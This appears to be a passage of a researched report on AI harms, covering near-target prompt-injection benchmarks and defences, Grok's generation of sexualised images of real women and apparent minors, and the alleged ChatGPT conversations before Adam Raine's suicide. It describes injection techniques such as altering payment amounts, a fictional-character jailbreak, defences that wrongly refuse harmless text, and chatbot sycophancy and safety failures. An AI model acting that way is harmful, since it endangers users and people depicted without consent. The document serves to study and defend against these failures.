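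The researchers used a model to write the instructions and checked them with both automated and human review. Each system received a message that retrieved material was untrusted, but had no other added defence. The table shows how often at least one of three attacks succeeded on tasks such as answering questions about a document or summarising it.

| Model | Unrelated order | Near-target error | Near-target harm |
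|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a near-target error in a third of the tasks, although it looks almost immune if you look only at the first column. Meta-SecAlign, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, did no better. All the attacks were written in advance and not adapted to any model, so a more persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

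Near-target attacks also worked on agents. In one banking example, the user wants a recurring payment of 50 to start on 1 April. One planted text changes the date to 2 April, which the researchers count as an error, and another raises the amount to 51, which they count as harm. On banking, travel and office tasks, at least one of three errors got through 7.5 percent of the time with Opus 5 and 32.4 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. For harmful changes, the figures were 2.8 and 5.7 percent. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions might not help here, because the user did ask for a payment to that account.

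Many of the errors counted in these figures would gain an attacker nothing, so the figures don't mean that a thief could steal from a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's users. Gong and colleagues caution that they haven't shown their method helps someone with a fixed goal, such as stealing tax documents. In the document tasks, human reviewers found that about 9 percent of the near-target errors they checked weren't errors. The researchers also turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and set it low for Opus 5, so the products people use may do better.

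An attacker who only wants a wrong answer may not need an instruction, as Guerra and colleagues showed with their invented claims. An instruction is more useful when the document also contains the right answer, as the planning notes did, because it tells the model which answer to use.

### Defences that react to the wrong cues

A defence can reject the attacks in a test because it has learned what they usually look like. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this by giving defended models harmless text. They tested five separate filters and two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, which they had trained with two published defences.

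The examples used to train such defences often put the attack at the end of the text. To test the effect of this, researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. After training with a defence called StruQ, Llama 3 refused 6 percent of the first questions and 90 percent of the second. Before that training, it refused 4 percent of the second questions. The defended model seems to have learned to treat whatever comes last as an attack.

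Single words could also trigger a false alarm. A filter from Protect AI rejected 53.9 percent of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "override". When the researchers removed those words, it rejected 23.8 percent. For Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the rate fell from 11.5 to 1.7 percent. For another filter, Lakera Guard, it fell only from 58.5 to 47.7 percent, so the words explain only part of that filter's false alarms.

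This study measured false alarms, not attacks that got through, and its models are much weaker than the ones in current consumer apps. But a defence that reacts to where attacks usually appear and the words they usually use may well miss one that differs in both. The NTBench results for Meta-SecAlign fit this explanation, since Meta-SecAlign comes from the same line of research as one of the defences Li and colleagues tested.

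False alarms are also a security problem. If a filter blocks half of the harmless documents that mention "override", the company will probably loosen it, or users will turn it off.

### Whether the problem is nearly solved

Some observers took Anthropic's browser result as a turning point. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted the result of zero successful attacks with OpenAI's admission seven months earlier that the problem might never go away. There is a reasonable case for this view, since the attack success rate without added protection fell from 31.5 to 3.7 percent between two Opus models, and auto mode stopped all the remaining attacks. Both results came from tests that give attackers more chances than a stranger with a web page usually gets, and the instructions people actually plant on the web are far cruder than those tested.

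However, Anthropic designed the browser test and ran it on its own product, and a company can only test attacks that it or its contractors have thought of. For earlier models, Anthropic had also reported results from a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders to attack the latest model, but the one for Opus 5 wasn't ready when the system card came out. There's no sign that Anthropic hid bad results, and the same card shows how easily attackers hijacked an unprotected Mythos 5.

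A model that blocks every attack in one test can still fail in a different setting or a later test. In February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test failed in all 200 attempts, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 57.1 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. By July, attacks in Anthropic's coding test were succeeding against the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. Changes to the attacks, the scenarios or the model may explain the difference between the two coding results.

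Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It prefers tests with an adaptive attacker, which changes its attack after seeing what the defence stops. Its coding test only partly meets this standard, because the attacker had learned on earlier models before Anthropic used it to test Opus 5.

Even if auto mode works as well in practice as it did in the test, it protects only the products that have it. Companies often build consumer apps on smaller, cheaper models, and some models are much easier to hijack than others. An attacker with 15 tries on Gray Swan's test is about 20 times as likely to hijack GPT-5.6 Luna as Opus 5.

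Some security experts think the problem is built into the technology. Willison (2025) quotes Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, who said in August 2025 that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Schneier and Barath Raghavan explained why in a later essay, which Willison also quotes. If a developer marks the boundaries of untrusted text, attackers can write the same marks. If the model ranks instructions by authority, attackers can claim a higher rank. If the developer adds a second model to check the first, attackers can try to fool that one too.

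The last point is too pessimistic about success rates, because fooling two models at once can be much harder than fooling one, as the auto mode results suggest. But it's right that none of these measures guarantees protection the way parameterised queries do against SQL injection.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about what "solved" means. On the evidence so far, a well-protected agent will stop nearly all familiar attacks. That could be good enough for booking a restaurant, where a rare failure does little harm, but it's much less reassuring for an agent with access to a bank account, especially since Zenity hijacked Claude for Chrome within weeks of the perfect score. Zenity may have attacked an older model or a version without auto mode, but its victims would have been using a real product, not a test set-up.

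### What a confirmation request asks of the user

The last safeguard is often to ask the user to approve the agent's action. OpenAI's agents ask for confirmation before some consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI tells users to check that the action is correct and that any information the agent shares is appropriate.

Some attacks are harder for users to spot than others. A request to send the chief executive a resignation letter would alarm almost anyone who had asked for an out-of-office reply. A recurring payment of 51 that should be 50 is much harder to notice, because the user has to remember the right amount and compare it with the one on the screen. If an attack changes the time in a workshop announcement, the agent may not ask the user to confirm at all, since it's only writing text.

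The older studies of security warnings that Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite give little reason to expect people to read these approval questions carefully. Those studies weren't about AI agents, but an agent working through dozens of steps could easily ask more often than the software they examined. Yair's attack on Gemini disguised the question, so even an attentive user could approve the wrong thing.

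Confirmation requests should therefore be rare and specific. Each should show the recipient, the amount and the data that will leave the user's account, in a form the model can't reword. Blocking clearly dangerous actions without asking, as auto mode can, gives the user fewer requests to read.

### Advice for people who use agents

The most dependable precaution is to limit what the agent can reach. An agent comparing hotel prices, for example, doesn't need access to email. OpenAI recommends using an agent without logins when the task allows, or logging in only to the sites the task requires. OpenAI's Atlas browser has since closed, but a separate browser profile with no saved passwords can serve much the same purpose.

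OpenAI also advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it hard for the agent to tell a stranger's instruction from part of the job. Asking for a list of messages that need a reply is safer, because forwarding a document clearly isn't part of that task. Narrow requests offer less protection against near-target attacks, so it's worth checking any amount, date, phone number or account number against the original before relying on it.

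Users should also leave the agent's protections on and avoid settings that let it act without asking, unless other software checks its actions. If a confirmation request mentions a person, site or file unrelated to the task, the safest response is to refuse and stop the agent, since whatever prompted the request may still be in the conversation.

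## Prompts that made Grok undress people in photographs

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X prompted Grok to alter photographs of women. Elon Musk's company xAI runs an account for Grok on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, mention that account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Precautions such as limiting an agent's logins could not have protected these women, because those precautions protect the person using the agent, and other people wrote the prompts.

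Some of the first requests came from adult-content creators who wanted sexualised pictures of themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out*. Copyleaks, which detects AI-generated material, found that users "almost immediately" made similar requests about women who did not appear to have consented, ABC 17 News reports. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, and the requests multiplied. Musk reposted some edits of public figures, which IBTimes UK says made the company seem to approve.

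### Why users didn't need a jailbreak

Few users had to trick Grok into undressing people in photographs. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Many used everyday words about clothing. AI Forensics also found cases where Grok complied with open requests for sexualised pictures of minors.

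This problem is technically much easier than prompt injection, because xAI knew which text was the request and could have checked both the request and the finished picture before Grok posted anything. But a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to the edit, so a filter can't distinguish a performer's request to edit her own picture from a stranger's request to edit it. The simplest solution is to refuse such edits of any real person, whoever asks.

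X made undressed images easy to produce. Users could have Grok edit any photograph on the site, and it posted the result as a public reply, often where the victim and her followers could see it. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, blamed the combination of a free image generator and a built-in way to distribute its pictures. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes her calling the scale "unprecedented".

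The company also seems to have put little effort into safety. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The team's small size may help explain how such plain requests got through, though it doesn't prove that the filters were bad.

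### How many pictures Grok made

Bouchaud also collected about 20,000 pictures that Grok had generated. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample from the pictures Grok had posted on X and used AI to help classify them. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gives a separate estimate for women only.

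| Estimate | Period | Pictures covered | Sexualised pictures | Apparent children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 collected | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| CCDH | 29 December to 9 January | Random 20,000 out of 4.6 million | 65% | 0.5% were sexualised and likely showed a child |
| The New York Times | Nine days | 4.4 million | At least 41% were sexualised pictures of women | Not part of this estimate |

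The two larger estimates are similar for women, at 1.8 million pictures from The New York Times and almost two million from CCDH. The figures for children measure different things. AI Forensics counted everyone who looked 18 or younger, in any kind of picture, and used Google's Gemini to judge their ages.

CCDH's widely quoted figure of 23,000 sexualised pictures of children comes from 101 pictures in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is enough to calculate a margin of error at 95 percent confidence:

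101 / 20,000 = 0.505%

1.96 × √(0.00505 × 0.99495 / 20,000) ≈ 0.098 percentage points

Applying this proportion to 4.6 million pictures gives about 23,000, plus or minus 4,500. The same calculation for all sexualised pictures gives 3 million, plus or minus about 30,000.

These margins cover only sampling error. Classification errors could matter more, especially for a rare category. If one in 500 of the sexualised adults in the sample had been misclassified as a child, that would account for about 26 of the 101 pictures. Children misclassified as adults would have the opposite effect. Vergnolle writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that number is the middle of a range, and CCDH's category isn't a legal finding.

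CCDH also didn't assess consent, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The 3 million therefore probably include pictures that people requested of themselves, and nobody has published a reliable count of those made against someone's will.

Reports conflict on how many suggestive pictures Grok made per hour. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 in 24 hours, while Bloomberg reported that she counted thousands per hour. Bloomberg's version is much more likely to be right, because CCDH's total works out to about 11,000 an hour.

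### What victims said

Ashley St Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, told the Guardian that his supporters were using Grok to make a form of revenge porn. TechSpot (2026) reports that they had used it to undress her in a photograph from her childhood. Indicator reports that users also had Grok sexualise a picture of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed days earlier.

Nobody seems to have measured how the pictures affected the people in them. St Clair describes public humiliation, which differs from the losses in most prompt injection cases. A bank can reverse a payment, but deleting a post from X doesn't remove copies of the picture or make people forget it.

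### What xAI changed, and what still worked

X's first response, at the start of January, was a warning from its Safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. xAI acknowledged lapses in its safeguards, but by 7 January it had not suspended image editing or given a timetable for changes, according to Zeale's *Global backlash mounts over Musk's Grok AI flooding X*.

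On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. The restriction was incomplete, and TechSpot updated its headline about the paywall to say that there wasn't one. Even a complete paywall would have been an odd remedy, because it would have reduced the number of people who could make such pictures without protecting anyone from those who paid.

On 14 January, X added technical limits on editing images of people to undress them, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Particle.news adds that the company banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes and blocked the feature where it was illegal.

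The changes made a clear difference on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of pictures it was tracking there had fallen below 10 percent by 13–14 January. The fall began before the last restrictions arrived, so earlier changes or a drop in requests must explain part of it.

AI Forensics, working with Wired, found that people could use Grok's own website and app to make far more explicit pictures than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. The standalone app reportedly still undressed real people after 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding pictures and videos from Grok's image generator that showed suspected minors, and it passed them to French regulators. These tests are almost a year old, so they don't show what Grok does today.

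### The defence that users are responsible

X's main defence, made in a warning to users, was that whoever writes the prompt is to blame. When a news agency asked about sexualised images of children, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women*. Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reports that Musk said critics wanted an "excuse for censorship".

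Users bear much of the blame, since they chose the photograph and asked for the edit. But unlike a company that sells photo-editing software, xAI made the picture with its own product and published it from an account it controls.

The free-expression objection is stronger than Musk's remark suggests, because a filter strict enough to stop the abuse will also block some lawful pictures, such as satire of a politician, a swimwear advertisement or an adult's edit of her own photograph. X accepted some of this loss when it banned revealing edits of real people. The objection is much weaker against a law that allows pictures made with consent, and none of these examples justifies allowing sexualised pictures of children.

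### Investigations without a verdict

Governments acted quickly in January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok, and India ordered X to remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible and review Grok's technology, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. French ministers reported X to prosecutors, who widened an existing investigation to include the deepfakes. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that the prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

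Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have X blocked in the UK. X introduced its technical limits on 14 January, after the investigation had opened and the blocks in Asia had begun, so pressure from governments may have helped even though the formal cases have moved slowly.

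Ofcom has little power over the Grok website, where AI Forensics found the most explicit pictures. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share material with one another, and it limits Ofcom's power over pictures that people make with a standalone chatbot. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom is therefore examining how X assessed and reduced the risk of such pictures spreading on X. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has opened its own investigation.

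On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties concerning illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that it has dropped, for now, its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X, which X corrected. That problem was not directly connected to the Grok reports that led to the investigation. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding on illegal content, but it promised another update before the end of the year.

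The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

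Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so the law required X to assess it in those reports. X could argue that Grok is a separate service and doesn't belong in them. If the Commission accepts that argument, other platforms that add a chatbot could leave it out of their own reports.

xAI faces lawsuits in the United States. One complaint alleges that the company failed to use "industry-standard guardrails", and a case reported in September alleges that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material.

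### Laws on intimate images

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026) reports that new American and British rules require platforms to remove AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. A deadline helps, but the victim usually has to find and report the image first, and Grok could make thousands more in the meantime.

The same study searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It concluded that deepfake pornography depicts, or is associated with, one in six of the women. Most of these cases were associations, such as a page that put a politician's portrait beside a link to an undressing app. The study found manipulated pictures of eight members, all women, still online.

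The EU has gone further. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate pictures of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent them from generating such material, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general chatbot such as Grok could fall into the second category. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

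It is less clear how many of Grok's pictures the ban would have covered. The ban covers realistic depictions of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activities, but many of the pictures on X showed people in underwear or swimwear. The Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines that may settle which pictures count.

### Nudify apps and other image generators

The ban's most obvious targets are "nudify" apps, which analyse the outline of a clothed body in a photograph and replace it with a generated naked one. According to Euronews (2026), these apps have been downloaded more than 705 million times in total, though one person can download several.

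Grok put far more of these pictures in public view than the other five leading websites for AI undressing pictures, which Oh found averaged 79 new ones an hour on 5 and 6 January. She could presumably count only published pictures, so her figures are weak evidence of how many people make in private.

Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz tested ten leading nudify sites for *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026). Nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. They uploaded a photorealistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main protection was a checkbox or pop-up where users confirmed that they had consent.

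The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. Many depend on larger companies. In the test, some sites used services from Google and the internet company Cloudflare, and two sent photographs to a model labelled as Alibaba's Qwen. Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites. Shultz and colleagues want these larger companies to have legal duties too, because the sites are often small and based abroad.

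The Commission has started by requesting information from some of these intermediaries, namely Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a target of deepfakes, was unimpressed by the first day. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," she told reporters, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

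Other leading chatbots seem to have been considerably stricter than Grok. Brandie Nonnecke, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg in January that Grok, unlike the others, set few limits on sexualised content showing real people, including minors. This is one specialist's assessment, and testing every chatbot with the same photographs would give better evidence.

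Such a test is hard to run, because a researcher who uploads a real person's photograph without consent may create an illegal picture. Using an invented face avoids this, but can't show whether a product would recognise and protect a real person. Mantzarlis and Shultz therefore want regulators either to see how nudify sites process photographs, or to create a legal safe harbour for tests with donated pictures.

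## ChatGPT's crisis safeguards and the death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Unlike the Grok users whose prompts harmed other people, Adam was himself at risk when he got past the app's safeguards. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

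Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the court has not yet decided what part ChatGPT played, if any. Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States or contact Samaritans in the UK.

### What the Raines allege

Most of what the public knows about Adam's conversations with ChatGPT comes from the *First Amended Complaint* by his family's lawyers, Edelson PC. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. Later that autumn he wrote to it about anxiety and loneliness, and in December he mentioned suicide. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on the app, and he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

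The lawyers describe a pattern in which Adam asked about a method and ChatGPT gave him information, sometimes with a crisis message, then kept answering when he asked for more. When he wrote that he intended to end his life that night, ChatGPT gently suggested that he reach out for help, and the conversation continued.

Some of the replies quoted in the complaint were better than others. In early March, ChatGPT told Adam that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". Later that month, it allegedly told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, it allegedly asked him to let their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him.

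OpenAI's software was also scoring Adam's messages for signs of self-harm. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 of them, 181 with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The lawyers say OpenAI never stopped a conversation with him, although ChatGPT routinely refuses other requests, such as for the full text of a copyrighted book.

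### The fictional character

ChatGPT did sometimes resist. In a March exchange described in the complaint, it told Adam that it could help make the details realistic if he was asking for a piece of writing, and that it was there for him too if he had personal reasons. When he asked a more specific question, it responded with crisis resources. He then wrote that he was building a character, and it answered.

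Adam's reply was technically a jailbreak, but if the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT had suggested the excuse itself. In the same message, it had acknowledged that the question might be personal, and the earlier conversations gave good reason to doubt the excuse.

The lawyers blame contradictions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave. The guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. A model that follows both instructions has little basis for questioning a user's stated purpose.

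Refusing to discuss suicide would be a poor solution, because novelists, students and nurses have legitimate reasons to ask about it. But a story rarely needs working instructions, so ChatGPT could discuss a character's state of mind but withhold details of methods from every user. As with refusing to undress any real person in a photograph, the app wouldn't have to find out whether the user is telling the truth.

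The Raines also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules to keep people talking. Until May 2024, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that". Days before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI told ChatGPT to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or end the conversation, though it still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations.

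OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives a different history, in which the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a company's written guidelines can differ from its training. There is also a reasonable case for the change, since someone who confides in an app and gets a flat refusal might not seek help elsewhere. That would justify continuing the conversation, but not giving information about self-harm methods.

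### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI responded in a court filing on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it.

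The family's complaint supports the second point, because it quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This makes it harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death, but it doesn't rule out that ChatGPT made things worse. Crisis safeguards most need to help people who already have suicidal thoughts.

Both sides also agree that ChatGPT showed Raine crisis messages. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times and treats this as evidence that it tried, while the family's lawyers call the messages perfunctory. If ChatGPT did refer him that many times in a few months, the referrals evidently weren't enough, and there was a strong case for trying something else much earlier.

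OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product. The Decoder reports that OpenAI claimed he intentionally got around the safety filters by disguising his intentions. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* quotes the filing as blaming "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". "Unforeseeable" is hard to accept, given that OpenAI says it had spent two years training its models to handle such messages.

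Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and said the company tried to find fault with everyone else, PC Gamer reports. OpenAI said the complaint had quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check whether the missing parts change the meaning of the quoted ones.

### The other lawsuits

On 3 February 2026, a judge ordered that the Raines' case and 11 others against OpenAI be handled together in California. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order also paused most proceedings until the court assigned a judge to the cases.

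The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December. The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

The original request to combine the lawsuits covered eight cases. Five concern deaths and only two involve minors, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Those two are about Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, who was 17. Even perfect protections for teenagers would therefore do nothing for most of the people in the eight cases.

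Similar lawsuits began with companion apps, which let people chat with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. According to a memorandum attached to the court's order, two of the law firms involved filed the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company in October 2024. The defendants were the companion app company Character.AI, its two founders and Google. By November 2025, the firms had taken on five more families with claims against the same defendants.

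Google also faces a lawsuit over Gemini. A North Carolina couple allege that the assistant, on a school-issued Chromebook, led their 13-year-old daughter into a life-threatening obsession, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Parents may have less control over a school's computer than over an account at home.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

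OpenAI published its account of ChatGPT's crisis safeguards on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. The company acknowledged that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but later, after many messages, give an answer that violates its rules.

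Even a safeguard that didn't weaken would have more chances to fail in a long conversation. Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply to one in 100 messages about self-harm, and each reply is independent of the others. Over 377 messages, the number OpenAI's software allegedly flagged, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is:

1 − 0.99^377 ≈ 0.977, or about 98 percent

If only one reply in 1,000 were unsafe, the chance would still be about 31 percent.

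The replies aren't actually independent, which probably makes the problem worse. Late in a conversation, the model is continuing a text that includes many of its own earlier replies. If those were intimate and accepting, another reply in the same style is more likely than a sudden refusal. Training that consists mostly of short conversations does little to train the model to break such a pattern.

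Models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Companies train models partly on people's judgements of their replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". When OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions, it also said that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

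A chatbot's agreement can harm users even if they never ask for anything forbidden. Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED that ChatGPT had made Mathias believe someone of his character was bound to suffer. In three sessions, the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, appeared 32 times. A filter that looks for dangerous requests would probably not flag a discussion of Greek philosophy.

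Long conversations also contain evidence that a single message lacks. Adam's lawyers say ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age and his description of the app as his "primary lifeline". Yet the tool that scored his uploads gave the last image he sent a self-harm risk of 0 percent. The lawyers argue that software looking at the whole history would have recognised the danger. OpenAI acknowledged in its August post that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is.

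### What the tests measured

Published safety scores can look very good when each test is a single question. According to the complaint, GPT-4o originally scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI asked it one question at a time. When OpenAI tested it in multi-turn conversations for a report on GPT-5 in August 2025, it scored 73.5 percent.

Extra chances to fail are unlikely to explain the whole drop. If the conversations had five rounds, for example, and the model was equally reliable in each, a score of 73.5 percent would mean that it failed about 6 percent of the time per reply:

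1 − 0.735^(1/5) ≈ 0.06

A test with single questions should have detected a failure rate that high. Either the newer test used harder questions or the earlier rounds made the model less safe. The complaint doesn't show which explanation is correct. A few rounds are also much shorter than several months of conversation.

The Raines say OpenAI could have found the problem before releasing GPT-4o. They allege that it compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch the model a day before a Google event. They also infer from the later report that OpenAI tested the model's safety almost entirely with single questions.

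OpenAI has since reported, based on its own tests, that GPT-5 gave unsuitable replies in mental health emergencies at least 25 percent less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that a further update, made after work with more than 170 mental health experts, cut replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. A parent can't work out from these relative figures alone how often the app still fails. An 80 percent cut could take the failure rate from 10 percent to 2 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

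By February 2026 the company was also simulating long conversations about mental health, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). These simulations are closer to how Adam used ChatGPT than single-question tests are. But simulated users follow patterns chosen by designers, and a real teenager may behave in ways the designers didn't expect.

In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which carry warning signs forward so later replies can take them into account. With the summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39 percent at responding safely in cases involving suicide and self-harm. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

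The summaries directly address the problem of missing context, and they could make a sudden claim about a fictional character less convincing. The lower accuracy score still matters because a mistake in a summary can affect many later replies. A novelist wrongly recorded as suicidal might keep getting crisis messages, while a summary that left out a serious warning could make someone at risk look safe. A better test of the fictional excuse would be to give a model the same history with and without the excuse and measure how much the answer changes.

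### Parental controls and alerts

In September 2025, the month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents receive safety notifications about a teenager's use of ChatGPT. Five months later, the company reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no figures for how many families had set up the controls or how many alerts were correct, and did not report what happened after the alerts. Engagement shows that some parents want the controls, but it does not show whether the controls prevent harm.

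Adam's parents learned about the conversations when they searched his devices after his death, so an alert might have made a difference. If the complaint's figures are right, a system that sent alerts only at confidence levels above 90 percent could have alerted them 23 times. But they would have needed to set up parental controls first, and parents who think their child uses an app only for homework may see no reason to.

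The strongest objection to alerts is that teenagers who expect a parent to find out may stop confiding or move to an app without alerts. Alerts are especially worrying if the teenager is in danger at home, because they could go to the person causing the harm. An alert that says only that a teenager may need support would reveal less than a full transcript, but it would also give parents less to act on.

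In August 2025 OpenAI said that people reviewed conversations in which users were planning to harm others, and might refer an imminent threat to law enforcement. It didn't refer cases of self-harm to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. That policy avoids sending police to someone's home because of a chatbot's mistake, but it makes other ways of reaching a person more important.

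In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adult users nominate a friend, relative or caregiver as a trusted contact. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Letting users choose the person answers part of the privacy objection. Human review should reduce false alarms, but it also means a stranger may read a very private conversation. People who feel most alone may also have nobody they want to nominate.

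### Age checks and limits on companion apps

Extra protections for minors depend on knowing who is a minor. A chatbot toy is obviously for children, but a general app has to ask users their age, check an identity document or estimate age from how someone uses the app. Users can easily lie about their age, and checking documents means collecting more sensitive data. Estimating age avoids the documents but misjudges the ages of some teenagers and adults.

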